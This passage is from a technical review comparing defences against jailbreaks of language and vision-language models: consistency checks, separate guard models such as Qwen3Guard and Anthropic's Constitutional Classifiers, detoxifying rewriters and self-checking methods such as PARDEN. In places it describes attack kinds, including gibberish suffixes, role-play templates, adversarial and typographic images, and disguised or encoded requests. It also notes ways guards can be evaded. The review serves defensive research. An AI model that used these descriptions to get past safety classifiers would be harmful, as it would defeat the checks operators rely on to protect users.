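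JailGuard's text set does not include GCG, and its seven types of jailbreak are mostly readable prompts, such as role-playing templates and requests that another language model has reworded. JailGuard's results are therefore better evidence than SmoothLLM's that jailbreaks other than gibberish suffixes are also fragile, at least on a model from 2023.

How fragile an attack is depends on how the prompt is altered. Scattered characters barely disturb a long template, and punctuation performed worst of all the mutators on template attacks. Translation caught 90% of the templates. Synonym replacement caught 97% of the prompts from TAP, a program that uses a language model to refine a request until it succeeds. The mixed version caught more than 70% of the attacks for ten of the twelve types. The result for one type, DeepInception, is weak evidence because only 2 of its 300 prompts had worked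 on GPT-3.5.

### How far to trust the tuning

Zhang and colleagues used 70% of their data to choose the threshold, the mutators and the probabilities, but their headline figures cover the whole set. This probably inflates the result only slightly, because there were so few settings to choose. Accuracy fell from 86.1% to 83.0% with random probabilities and to 79.2% with three randomly chosen mutators, both still above SmoothLLM's 74.3%. The threshold does not need to be exact either, since most mutators kept an accuracy of about 80% with thresholds from 0.01 to 0.1.

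A bigger concern is that the other 30% of the data contains the same 15 types of attack. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the settings are specific to the target model and that performance may not hold on unseen attacks. They advise operators to retune JailGuard for their own systems. Although the check needs no list of harms, retuning it requires a collection of attacks that work on those systems.

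They tried one newer model, GPT-4o, on 100 attack prompts, and the detection rates of the various mutators rose by 2 to 13 percentage points. That test included no harmless prompts, so it doesn't show whether false alarms rose too.

It is also unclear what the divergence measures. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* points out that a model may refuse a harmful request in one run and comply in the next, even if the prompt stays the same. Some of the divergence that JailGuard detects must come from this ordinary variation. Zhang and colleagues do not include a comparison with eight unaltered copies of the prompt, which would show how much the mutators add.

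In most of JailGuard's errors, one of its three mutators would have given the right verdict on its own, but the random mixture gave the wrong one. Always picking the right mutator would bring accuracy to 95.9% on text and 98.2% on images, but that would require identifying the right mutator before determining whether the input was an attack. The other errors included open-ended harmless requests and mild attacks that the target model answered every time, such as a question about smuggling presented as help with a story.

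### Consistency checks on images

Attackers can use images in two ways. An adversarial image contains faint changes, found by optimisation, that make the model more likely to comply. A typographic attack puts the harmful words in the picture, so that the text of the prompt looks innocent. JailGuard's image set has 200 attacks of each kind, all successful on MiniGPT-4, and 600 harmless inputs. The mixed version flagged 88.3% of the attacks and 20.7% of the harmless inputs, for an accuracy of 82.9%. The better of two other defences had an accuracy of 70.7% and flagged only 34% of the attacks.

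Other researchers got very different results. In *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) ran JailGuard on 800 pairs of a harmful request and an adversarial image. The share it flagged depended on the target model: 94% with GPT-4V, 77.5% with Qwen-VL, 69.5% with MiniGPT-4, 39.5% with LLaVA-1.5 and 32.3% with InstructBLIP. Xu and colleagues attribute the spread to safety training. If a model does not refuse the altered copies, JailGuard has no contrast between answers to detect. They did not restrict the test to attacks that worked. GPT-4V resisted most of these attacks, so its figure probably includes many cases where it refused every copy.

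This consistency check therefore adds least for models that lack safety training, which need the most help. It can reveal that safety training worked on some altered copies of a prompt and failed on others, but it cannot make up for missing training.

Nian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *JailDAM*, tested JailGuard on three collections of attacks that hide harmful requests in the structure of an image. They report the AUROC, which is the probability that a detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. JailGuard scored 0.80 on JailBreakV-28K, but 0.52 on FigStep and 0.47 on MM-SafetyBench. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, measured 0.86, 0.83 and 0.77 for JailGuard on MM-SafetyBench with three other target models. Jing, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGuard*, report the same figures as Nian and colleagues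 to four decimal places, so they appear not to have run a separate test.

The target model can explain only part of this conflict. Nian and colleagues ran JailGuard on a version of MiniGPT-4, the model family for which Zhang and colleagues had tuned it, and Zhang and colleagues took their typographic attacks from MM-SafetyBench. The formula Nian and colleagues give for JailGuard includes only the distance between answers and omits the rule for unanimous refusals. If they also left that rule out of the test, every attack the model consistently refused would have received a low score and counted as a miss, which could have lowered the result to the level of guessing.

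Xu and colleagues proposed their own consistency test, CIDER, which examines the input without using the target model. It denoises the image for 350 steps and, every 50 steps, measures how similar the image is to the text of the request. An adversarial image becomes less similar to a harmful request as the denoiser removes the attacker's changes, while a clean image's similarity stays about the same. If the similarity drops by more than a threshold, CIDER refuses the request. It flagged 79.7% of the adversarial pairs, regardless of the target model.

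CIDER's threshold let 95% of clean images through during tuning, yet the protected models' scores on ordinary visual tasks fell by about 30%. The tuning paired clean images with harmful questions, and the threshold may give different results with ordinary ones. JailGuard's false alarms come from variety in the target model's answers, whereas CIDER can block a harmless request before the model answers.

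Images also allow a form of voting with a firmer guarantee than text does, because small changes to pixel values are easy to define and measure. According to *PDA* (2026), most smoothing methods for models that take images deal with classification in particular architectures, not with generated answers. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, turned generated answers into a classification problem. They add random noise to many copies of the image, leave the text alone, and have a second model label each answer harmful or harmless. If a share p of the noisy copies gets harmless answers, with p above one half, then no change to the image smaller than

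R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can turn the majority harmful. Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. At their setting of σ = 0.5, R is 0.64 if p is 0.9 and 1.16 if p is 0.99. In practice they estimate a cautious lower limit for p from a sample of noisy copies. A hundred copies gave about 60% of the distance that they could guarantee with a thousand.

Seferis and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds even if the second model makes mistakes, as long as its error rate is below one half. But the proof assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions. If the second model passed some harmful answers and never flagged a harmless one, the estimate of p would be too high.

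The guaranteed distance is also small. R is the straight-line distance across all the pixel values. If those values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by one step out of 255 already amounts to a distance of 1.5. The guarantee therefore leaves out many changes too faint for a person to see, although the noise may still disrupt them in practice. The guarantee also protects only refusals that the model already gives. For one of the four requests that Seferis and colleagues plotted results for, the target model, LLaVA 1.6, gave mostly harmful answers to the noisy copies, so there was no safe majority to certify.

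## The case for a separate harm detector, with or without a rewriter

A consistency check relies on the target model to refuse at least some copies of a harmful request. A separate harm detector is trained separately, so it can protect a model that never refuses anything, without changing that model.

The main argument for a separate detector is that recognising a harmful answer is easier than never writing one. Without a detector, the target model has to respond safely to every prompt that anyone might devise, whereas a detector only has to classify answers as harmful or harmless. *MLLM-Protector* (Pi, Han and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument for models that accept images, where the difference in difficulty is greatest. Images can vary in far more ways than sentences, so safety training can hardly cover them all, but the answers are still ordinary text.

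Pi and colleagues supported the argument by measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text a higher probability. When a harmful request arrived as text, harmless answers had an average perplexity of 1.24 and harmful ones 1.93, so the harmless answers were more probable. When the request arrived in an image, the harmful answers were more probable, with an average perplexity of 1.60 against 1.99 for the harmless ones. The researchers compare images to a foreign language that the safety training never covered.

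They also tried fine-tuning the target model itself, LLaVA-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 60,000 harmful questions with images, paired with harmless answers. Attack success on requests spelled out in an image rose from 61.1% to 63.6%, although the paper's text calls the result a marginal gain in safety. The model's score on GQA, a test of questions about pictures, fell from 62.0 to 49.2. The score was 60.8 with a separate detector and rewriter instead of the fine-tuning. One unsuccessful run is weak evidence against safety training in general, but it shows that retraining the target model can hurt its performance without making it safer.

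A separate detector also lets operators apply different rules to the same model. A medical service may need to answer sexual questions that an app for children should not. Piet and colleagues' point about frequent retraining also applies to harm detectors. Training the detector in MLLM-Protector took about an hour on eight graphics processors and did not change the target model.

### How developers build a guard model

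Later guard models followed the design of Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes Llama Guard as a single language model that follows an instruction to classify both prompts and responses using a list of risks. According to *NExT-Guard* (2026), Llama Guard 3 and 4 output "safe" or "unsafe", often with the category of harm. Because the model generates its verdict as a word, the probability of "unsafe" can serve as the score.

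*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes in more detail how a guard model was made. For the part of Qwen3Guard that checks responses, the team defined eight categories of harm: violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, personal information, self-harm, unethical acts, political falsehoods and copyright violations. They then assembled 1.19 million labelled samples, 59% of them responses.

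Models with safety training seldom write harmful answers, so Zhao and colleagues got them from base models, which have only been pre-trained. They also paired dangerous questions with similarly worded harmless ones, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that the guard would not learn to react to "how to make". Several Qwen models voted on the label for each sample.

A third label, "controversial", covers answers whose harmfulness depends on the setting. To find such cases, the researchers split the data in half. They trained two guards on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples, and had both label the other half. They labeled a sample controversial when the two guards disagreed. An operator can run Qwen3Guard in a strict mode that treats controversial answers as unsafe, or a loose mode that treats them as safe.

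Researchers usually compare guard models by F1, which combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful:

F1 = 2 · precision · detection rate / (precision + detection rate).

A detector that flags 90 of 100 harmful answers and 8 of 100 harmless ones has a precision of 90/98, or 91.8%, and an F1 of 90.9%. The table shows averages over six public collections of labelled responses. The HaloGuard figure comes from Lenin and colleagues. The others come from scores that Zhao and colleagues published, with Qwen3Guard in strict mode.

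| Guard model | Parameters (billions) | When it judges | Average F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 | complete answer | 70.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | complete answer | 68.9 |
| WildGuard | 7 | complete answer | 81.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 | complete answer | 83.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 4 | every token | 81.0 |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0.8 | every token | 83.6 |

*Predict, Don't React* (2026), which presents another streaming guard, gives the same averages for the two Qwen3Guard models.

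Size explains little of the variation, some of which reflects disagreement about what counts as harm. Llama Guard 3 scores 84.5% on HarmBench, a collection of plainly harmful requests, close to the largest Qwen3Guard's 87.2%. On SafeRLHF, a collection of questions and answers with human safety labels, Llama Guard 3 scores only 45.2%, compared with 70.5% for the largest Qwen3Guard. A guard that faithfully follows one set of rules will lose points on a collection whose labellers followed different rules.

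Zhao and colleagues found this inconsistency more pronounced for prompts than for responses. They suggest that some labellers mark any risky prompt as unsafe, while others let borderline prompts pass because the model may still answer them safely. A labeller who can see the answer has less to guess, which slightly favours checking outputs. However, these scores are little evidence of resistance to attack, and Zhao and colleagues warn that rewording or obscuring a request may get it past Qwen3Guard.

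### Scoring each token

Most chat services show the answer as the target model generates it. A guard that needs the complete answer can therefore detect harm only after the user has seen the text, unless the operator withholds the answer until it is finished. A streaming check avoids this problem by scoring the text after every token.

Qwen3Guard-Stream adds a small classification layer to a Qwen3 language model. At each token, the layer turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the labels safe, controversial and unsafe. Training it requires a label for every token, but human annotators seldom agree on the exact token where an answer becomes harmful, so Zhao and colleagues located that point automatically.

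1. Cut a harmful answer off after each token, and have several language models continue from there.
2. Have the complete-answer version of Qwen3Guard judge the results. If at least 85% are unsafe or controversial, the token is a candidate.
3. Have a much larger model judge the cut-off text alone, without guessing what might follow.
4. Take the first token that passes both tests. It and all later tokens get the label of the whole answer, and the earlier ones count as safe.

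The third step is there because some models continue even a harmless opening in a harmful direction. In use, Qwen3Guard-Stream flags an answer only when two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial, which reduces false alarms from a single odd word. People marked the first harmful sentence in 813 answers, and the first flagged token fell in that sentence nearly 86% of the time. The streaming version's F1 was about two points lower than that of the version that checks complete answers.

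Astroware AI's HaloGuard 2.0, released in November 2026, reads the prompt together with the answer. An early version had a flaw that such scores can hide. Lenin and colleagues first trained the guard on 478,532 responses, about 30% of them unsafe. In 98% of the unsafe ones, the harm began with the first token. The guard could therefore do well by judging the prompt and ignoring the answer, and it learned to do that. When they gave it pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, it classified only 13.9% of the pairs correctly.

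They corrected this with 106,043 more responses that targeted the guard's mistakes. Half of these were unsafe, and about half of the unsafe ones began harmlessly. Averaging the weights of the original and retrained models raised F1 from 72.8% to 83.6% and removed 38% of the false positives. The final guard stops an answer if one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. The higher threshold catches very short harmful answers, and the lower one catches answers that gradually become harmful.

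*SentGuard* (2026) describes a guard that runs at the end of each sentence, rather than after every token or only once the response is complete. While the guard checks one sentence, the target model writes the next, and the user sees only sentences that have passed. This lets the guard judge complete thoughts but adds a short delay.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard cover many kinds of harm, while researchers at Anthropic built classifiers for a narrow range of very dangerous knowledge. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original method, which Cunningham and colleagues later developed further.

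It begins with a constitution, a list of rules in plain language. For the automated tests, the harmful part of the list covered acquiring, producing and using chemical weapons. The harmless part included school chemistry, cooking, common medicines and many everyday tasks. It also included crimes unrelated to chemistry, because the researchers wanted these classifiers to detect only chemical weapons risks and planned for other safeguards to handle the rest.

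A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse then writes questions and answers for every category, and another model removes any refusals. The researchers create more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and by applying known kinds of jailbreak to them. To cover a new danger, they change the rules and generate new data instead of collecting examples by hand.

The harmless rules mattered as much as the harmful ones. Including data generated from the harmless rules improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40%, even though the training set already contained ordinary harmless text. This is probably because a classifier trained on many harmless examples near the boundary gives such examples lower scores. The operator can then lower the threshold to catch more attacks without raising more false alarms.

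The input classifier is a language model fine-tuned to state whether a conversation is harmful. It also blocks attempts to agree on a code with the target model, because the output classifier could not understand an answer in that code. The output classifier reads only the answer. It is a language model with an extra layer that computes a harm score after each token, and training minimises

L = λ · L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, p(t)), summed over t from 1 to T.

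T is the number of tokens in the answer, y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 otherwise, and p(t) is the score after t tokens. BCE, binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the correct label. L_NTP, weighted by λ, is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly. It discourages the model from fitting the harm labels too closely.

Anthropic's training gives every partial answer the label of the complete one. The harmless opening of a harmful answer therefore counts as harmful, whereas Qwen3Guard's training counts it as safe. Anthropic's classifier thus learns to predict whether an answer will become harmful.

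The scores also have to suit a system that cannot take back a decision to stop. If the raw score crosses the threshold once and then falls, the user has still lost the rest of the answer. Sharma and colleagues therefore wanted to train on the highest score so far. But then only one token in each answer would affect the training, which can make it unstable. Their solution was to blend the two:

p(t) = (1 − ω) · s(t) + ω · max(s(1), …, s(t)),

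where s(t) is the raw score. The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training.

### What the automated tests found

Sharma and colleagues used the classifiers to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. They disguised ten questions about chemical weapons by combining many kinds of jailbreak, then discarded prompts that did not work even on a model without safety training. The main test used 5,681 prompts with disguises that the classifiers had not been trained on. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to less than 5%. With the classifiers in place, no single disguise got answers to all ten questions.

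An attack counted as successful only if the answer covered at least a quarter of the topics in an unrestricted model's answer, including two harmful ones, so the figure excludes smaller leaks. The researchers also seem to have chosen the thresholds using the same collection of attacks, but this probably inflates the result only slightly because there were just two thresholds to set.

Those figures come from judging complete answers. In a sample of 10,000 attacks, the researchers also cut answers off where the output classifier would have stopped them, leaving only the text a user would have seen. That text was already harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17%.

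The output classifier did better on unfamiliar disguises than on familiar ones. A disguise changes the prompt, but the answer may look much the same whichever disguise produced it. Sharma and colleagues also suspect that some of the stranger jailbreaks made the target model write worse answers, which looked more suspicious. The result is good evidence that answers vary less than prompts, at least when the attacker has not also tried to disguise the answer.

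It is harder to tell how much of the protection came from checking outputs. On a sample of prompts from human testers, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against safety training alone, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both input and output classifiers. The output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that the input classifier missed, but few attacks were left by then.

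The tests also qualify the claim that recognising harm is easy. On SafeRLHF, Pi and colleagues found that a detector with 0.12 billion parameters reached an average accuracy of 82.3%, and one nearly sixty times larger reached 85.1%. They concluded that a small detector is enough. But Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers kept catching more attacks at the same false positive rate. A small detector may be enough for SafeRLHF, where the answers are mostly direct replies to direct questions, but not for the disguised requests on a technical subject that Sharma and colleagues tested.

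### MLLM-Protector: a detector with a rewriter

MLLM-Protector adds two separate models to a multimodal large language model (MLLM), which accepts images as well as text. A harm detector reads the MLLM's answer, and a detoxifier rewrites it if necessary.

Pi and colleagues built the detector from a language model with 3 billion parameters, replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number. The detector takes only the answer as input, without the image or the question. They trained it on about 370,000 answers. About 300,000 came from SafeRLHF, and ChatGPT generated another 20,000, a safe and a harmful answer to each of about 10,000 questions. The remaining 50,000 came from ordinary conversations about images, which they labelled harmless so that the detector would not flag normal use.

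With N questions, each with one safe and one harmful answer, the training minimises

L = −(1/N) · Σ [hᵢ · ln φ(aᵢ) + (1 − hᵢ) · ln(1 − φ(aᵢ))], summed over all 2N answers.

Here hᵢ is 1 if answer aᵢ is harmless and 0 if it is harmful, and φ(aᵢ) is the detector's estimate of the probability that the answer is harmless. If the estimate is 0.9, a harmless answer adds 0.11 to the sum and a harmful one adds 2.30, so confident mistakes add the most.

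The detoxifier is a language model with 7 billion parameters. Its training examples are triplets of a question, a harmful answer and a safe answer. It receives the question and the harmful answer, and learns to produce the safe one token by token. For each triplet the loss is

−Σ ln P(sₜ | question, harmful answer, rewrite so far), summed over the tokens of the safe answer,

where sₜ is the next token of the safe answer. The detoxifier reads the text of the question but has no access to the image.

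In use, the system repeats the following steps at each turn of a conversation.

1. The target model receives the image, the text and the conversation so far, and writes an answer.
2. The detector scores the answer.
3. If the score indicates harm, the detoxifier rewrites the answer. Otherwise the answer stays as it is.
4. The system shows the result to the user and adds it to the conversation.

Because the rewritten answer goes into the conversation, the target model does not see its own harmful draft at the next turn. (The printed algorithm empties the history at every turn, which would defeat the last step. It also defines a marker for the first turn that it never uses, so Pi and colleagues probably meant to empty the history only once.)

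They tested the system on six kinds of request from MM-SafetyBench. Each question came in four forms: as text, with a generated picture of the subject, with the key words written in an image, and with the picture and words together. The table gives attack success rates for LLaVA-7B as percentages.

| Kind of request | All four forms, no defence | All four forms, defended | Picture and words, no defence | Picture and words, defended |
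|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 46.16 | 1.55 | 77.32 | 0.00 |
| Hate speech | 27.02 | 1.68 | 47.85 | 3.07 |
| Malware | 45.78 | 6.25 | 70.45 | 9.09 |
| Fraud | 42.25 | 5.68 | 66.88 | 7.79 |
| Pornography | 34.32 | 18.54 | 53.21 | 42.20 |
| Privacy violation | 32.69 | 14.57 | 51.08 | 16.55 |
| Average | 38.04 | 8.05 | 61.13 | 13.12 |

On FigStep, the average fell from 79.3% to 6.3%.

Pornography is the clear exception, and Pi and colleagues do not explain it. When the image contained only the key words, with no picture, the defence cut attack success on the same questions from 53.21% to 7.34%, so a general failure to recognise sexual content cannot be the whole reason. Adding a picture must have changed the answers in a way that made the detector or the detoxifier fail. The published figures cover only the final text shown to the user, so they cannot show which of the two failed.

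### Blocking, rewriting or starting again

The simplest way to handle a flagged answer is to replace it with a fixed refusal. Pi and colleagues object that this breaks the flow of the conversation and ignores what the user asked. A good rewrite can explain why the model will not help, or keep the rest of an answer when only one paragraph is harmful. This matters most to users who asked an innocent question and got a harmful answer.

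In practice, the gain may be smaller. The example safe answers that Pi and colleagues show for their training data are mostly short refusals with a reason attached. A detoxifier that imitates them will produce a more polite refusal more often than a useful answer.

Rewriting also creates a risk that blocking does not, because the detoxifier works from the harmful text and can soften the tone while leaving a dangerous detail in place. MLLM-Protector releases the rewrite without running the detector on it. An operator could add that check and return a fixed refusal if the rewrite failed it.

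False alarms are a different problem, because the detoxifier was trained only on harmful answers and was not trained to leave good ones unchanged. The detector misjudged about 15% of the harmless answers in one of its two test sets. The detoxifier may turn a correct answer into a refusal or change its content, and the user may not notice, whereas a block would be visible. The damage on standard questions was slight. With MLLM-Protector, LLaVA-7B lost 1.2 points on GQA and gained 0.4 on MM-Vet, a broader test of skills with images.

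Later designs handle these problems differently. Aligner (2024) has no detector and passes every answer through a small correcting model, whose training includes examples where it should copy the answer unchanged. ECSO (2024) has no separate rewriter. If the target model judges its own answer harmful, ECSO replaces the image with a written description and has the model answer again. The model's original safety training is more likely to work when the request is in text, as the perplexity measurements would suggest.

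A detector can also catch harm midway through an answer and send the model back to an earlier point. Zhao and colleagues combined Qwen3Guard-Stream with CARE, a method that holds back the latest 40 tokens. When the guard flags the text, CARE deletes the held-back part, prompts the target model to reflect on the problem and lets it continue, up to five times. The share of safe answers from Qwen3-4B, a small model, rose from 64.7% to 95.7% when measured with WildGuard, and from 47.5% to 85.7% when measured with a large Qwen model. A score for answer quality rose from 50.0 to 66.4. The answer keeps its style because no second model rewrites it, but the method works only if the target model can continue safely.

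### The objection that the model itself should refuse

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) doubt that a detector is the right remedy. In *MM-SafetyBench*, they argue that models "should inherently possess the ability to identify malicious queries", and that the best defence is to activate that ability. They put a safety prompt before each question, a sentence that tells the model to refuse harmful questions and explain why. This needs no training and no second model.

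A revised version of the paper compares it with MLLM-Protector on all thirteen kinds of request in the collection, using the form that combines picture and words. The table gives attack success rates for LLaVA as percentages.

| Kind of request | No defence | MLLM-Protector | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 77.32 | 0.00 | 5.15 |
| Hate speech | 47.85 | 3.07 | 3.07 |
| Malware | 70.45 | 9.09 | 6.82 |
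| Physical harm | 62.50 | 10.42 | 4.86 |
| Economic harm | 15.57 | 11.36 | 0.00 |
| Fraud | 66.88 | 7.79 | 5.84 |
| Pornography | 53.21 | 42.20 | 11.93 |
| Political lobbying | 96.73 | 24.18 | 30.07 |
| Privacy violation | 51.08 | 16.55 | 2.88 |
| Legal opinion | 96.92 | 31.54 | 33.85 |
| Financial advice | 100.00 | 78.44 | 44.91 |
| Health consultation | 100.00 | 75.38 | 25.69 |
| Government decisions | 99.33 | 29.53 | 46.98 |
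| Average | 72.14 | 26.11 | 17.08 |

Financial advice, health consultation and pornography account for nearly all of the difference between the averages. Over the other ten rows, the detector averages 14.4% and the prompt 14.0%. For finance and health, MM-SafetyBench counts an answer as unsafe if it gives advice without stating that the model is unqualified. An answer about retirement savings can fail that test without containing anything labeled harmful in MLLM-Protector's training data. For these two subjects, the gap comes mostly from different rules about what counts as unsafe, and retraining the detector on MM-SafetyBench's rules might remove much of it.

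That reply is only partly convincing. Pi and colleagues chose six kinds of request for their own tests, covering the harms they designed their two extra models to handle. The one-sentence safety prompt did better on these requests, averaging 5.9% against the detector's 13.1%.

The better reply is that the safety prompt relies on the target model following instructions, and a detector does not. Liu and colleagues report that the prompt helped the other models they tested less than it helped LLaVA, which they attribute to weaker instruction-following. They also did not measure how often the prompt made LLaVA refuse harmless questions, so the low attack success may have come with more of these refusals. An operator can also use both defences, since the prompt acts before the answer and the detector acts after it.

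Developers can also use a detector to train the target model to answer safely without one. Zhao and colleagues used Qwen3Guard to score answers during reinforcement learning of Qwen3-4B. When they rewarded only safety, the model's refusal rate on a test of mostly harmful prompts rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. When they also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals, the refusal rate was 5.3%, and WildGuard classified 98.1% of the answers as safe, compared with 95.7% for the untrained model with CARE and the streaming guard. The gap was wider when both versions wrote out their reasoning before answering, with 97.4% for the trained model and 88.9% for CARE.

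These results favour Liu and colleagues' view that safety should be built into the model, although building it in required a separate detector. However, the training prompts came from the same collection as the test prompts, so the model had been trained on attacks similar to those in the test. It would also need more training whenever the operator changed the rules, whereas CARE would need only a new guard.

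## The case for letting the model judge its own answer

The target model can also act as its own harm detector. After it generates an answer, the operator sends the answer back to it with a request to judge whether the answer is harmful. This requires no second model, and the check draws on everything the target model learned about harm, including from the safety training that failed to stop the answer.

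A model might catch harm in its own answer that it failed to avoid while writing it. It writes token by token without planning the rest, so many attacks only have to get it to begin with a phrase of agreement, after which a harmful continuation is more probable than a refusal. Zhang, Zhang and Foerster (2024) call this the auto-regressive trap in *PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?*. When the model checks a finished answer, it can see the whole text and isn't continuing from that opening phrase. If the check takes place in a new context, meaning a separate conversation with none of the earlier text, the model doesn't see the attacker's prompt either.

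Another argument is that the judge improves whenever the model does. A separate guard model improves only when its developer retrains it. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* argues that detecting misuse is a capability, so developers should use more powerful models for it. The same essay finds that frontier models lack "metacognitive coherence", which means roughly that they do not always act on what they can recognise. A model may answer a question that it would label harmful if asked, and self-checking is a way to ask it.

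### A plain question about harm

Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Self Defense*, tried the simplest version. They put the answer into a fixed prompt with a yes-or-no question about whether the text contains harmful content. They then sent this prompt to a new instance of the model, without the user's request or the earlier conversation.

They tested GPT-3.5 and the smallest Llama 2, collecting 50 harmful and 50 benign answers from each. To get the harmful answers, they gave Llama 2 the start of a compliant answer to finish, and presented the request to GPT-3.5 as fiction or as serving a good purpose. Each model then judged both sets of answers. The table shows the percentages each model flagged with the text first in the prompt and with the question first.

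| Judge | Model that wrote the answers | Harmful, text first | Benign, text first | Benign, question first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 98 | 9 | 42 |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 100 | 38 | 80 |

The order mattered a great deal for Llama 2. When the question came first, the model flagged even instructions for opening a spreadsheet, apparently because the question made it more likely to judge any text that followed as harmful.

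The samples are too small to support Phute and colleagues' conclusion that their method cut attack success to "virtually 0". Catching 49 harmful answers out of 50 is compatible with a true detection rate of about 90%, and raising no false alarms in 50 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 6%. They also selected explicitly harmful Llama 2 answers by hand, and their attempt to reproduce GCG failed, so the test includes no suffixes found by search. Still, both models usually recognised harm in answers they had written themselves, and self-checking depends on that ability.

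### Asking the model to repeat itself

The same question did worse in a larger test. Zhang, Zhang and Foerster asked it of Llama 2 about harmful answers and about answers to 552 harmless instructions. When Llama 2 caught 90% of the harmful answers, it also wrongly flagged 24.8% of the benign ones. They suspected the question was at fault, because safety training teaches a model to refuse requests but not to label texts. Models asked for a label often replied that they needed more context.

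PARDEN therefore turns the check into a request that the model can refuse.

1. Place the complete answer in a new prompt, with a few examples of texts and their repetitions, and ask the model to repeat it.
2. Generate the repetition by always taking the most probable token, so that chance adds no errors.
3. Measure how much the repetition overlaps with the original.
4. If the overlap is below a threshold, show the user the attempted repetition, which is normally a refusal. Otherwise show the original answer.

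The measure of overlap is BLEU, which researchers devised to compare machine translations with human ones:

BLEU = BP · exp(Σ wₙ · ln pₙ), summed over n from 1 to N.

Here pₙ is the share of n-word sequences in one text that also occur in the other, and N is usually 4. The weights wₙ are usually equal and add up to 1, and BP is a penalty for a text that is too short. An identical copy scores 1. Suppose the original is "mix red and blue to get purple" and the repetition has "make" instead of "get". Then 6 of 7 single words, 4 of 6 pairs, 3 of 5 triples and 2 of 4 four-word sequences match, which gives a BLEU score of 0.64. One changed word lowers the score this much only because the text is so short.

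For Llama 2, benign answers scored 0.946 on average, with most near 1.0. Harmful answers averaged 0.435, and refusals mostly scored between about 0.2 and 0.6. Refusals can score well above zero because they often name the subject they decline to repeat. After Llama 2 wrote a fake news story about a cyber attack, its refusal to repeat the story mentioned the attack and scored 0.49. Its refusal to repeat a malware script shared almost nothing with the code and scored 0.045. When asked the plain question, Llama 2 had judged both the story and the script harmless.

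Any threshold between 0.6 and 1.0 separates most of the two groups. A higher threshold catches more of the refusals that resemble the original answer, but also flags more benign answers that the model copied inaccurately. If both sets of scores followed bell curves with the published averages and spreads, a threshold of 0.64 would catch 90% of harmful answers and flag about one benign answer in 5,000. The measured rate was about one in 50, so the model must repeat a small group of benign answers much less accurately than the rest.

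Long answers probably account for some of them. Zhang, Zhang and Foerster found that repetitions drift away from the original as errors build up, and that the model also copies gibberish poorly. Stopping the repetition after 60 tokens raised the AUROC from 0.954 to 0.960, even though the model still read the whole answer. When the repetition stopped after only five tokens, the AUROC was 0.944 with examples in the prompt and 0.757 without them.

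The next table compares repetition with the plain question when each catches 90% of the harmful answers. "Instructions" are answers to requests for harmful help, and "abuse" is mostly insults and threats. The last two columns give false positive rates as percentages.

| Judge | Model that wrote the harmful answers | Kind of harm | Plain question | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | instructions | 24.8 | 2.0 |
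| Llama 2 | Mistral | instructions | 66.7 | 7.4 |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | abuse | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Llama 2 | Mistral | abuse | 7.3 | 1.1 |
| Llama 2 | Claude 2.1 | abuse | 13.4 | 10.7 |
| Mistral | Mistral | instructions | 94.8 | 100.0 |

Claude 2.1 answered the plain question with only a yes or a no, so the researchers could not adjust the detection threshold. The plain question caught 69.2% of the model's own abusive outputs with a false positive rate of 2.7%, while repetition caught 90% with a false positive rate of 1.1%.

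The version of Mistral in this test had no safety training and produced harmful content whenever asked. It repeated harmful answers as readily as benign ones, so a threshold high enough to catch 90% of the harmful answers also flagged every benign one. Asking it the plain question hardly worked either. So self-checking, like a consistency check, needs a model with safety training.

PARDEN also missed answers that contained nothing harmful but served a harmful purpose, such as fake product reviews. The model was not shown the user's request for a fake review, so it had no reason to refuse to repeat the review.

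### Training Claude to assess its conversations

If models are bad at labelling harm because nobody trained them to do it, a developer can add that training. Zhang, Zhang and Foerster suggested this in 2024, and Anthropic has since done it for Claude. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, add a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking it to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude's assessment contains

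- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request,
- the kind of harm,
- a priority score for human review,
- whether Claude refused, and
- one sentence explaining the verdict.

Claude has the whole conversation in its context when it judges its answer, unlike the judge in LLM Self Defense or PARDEN. The assessment takes little compute because Claude's computations for that text are still in memory.

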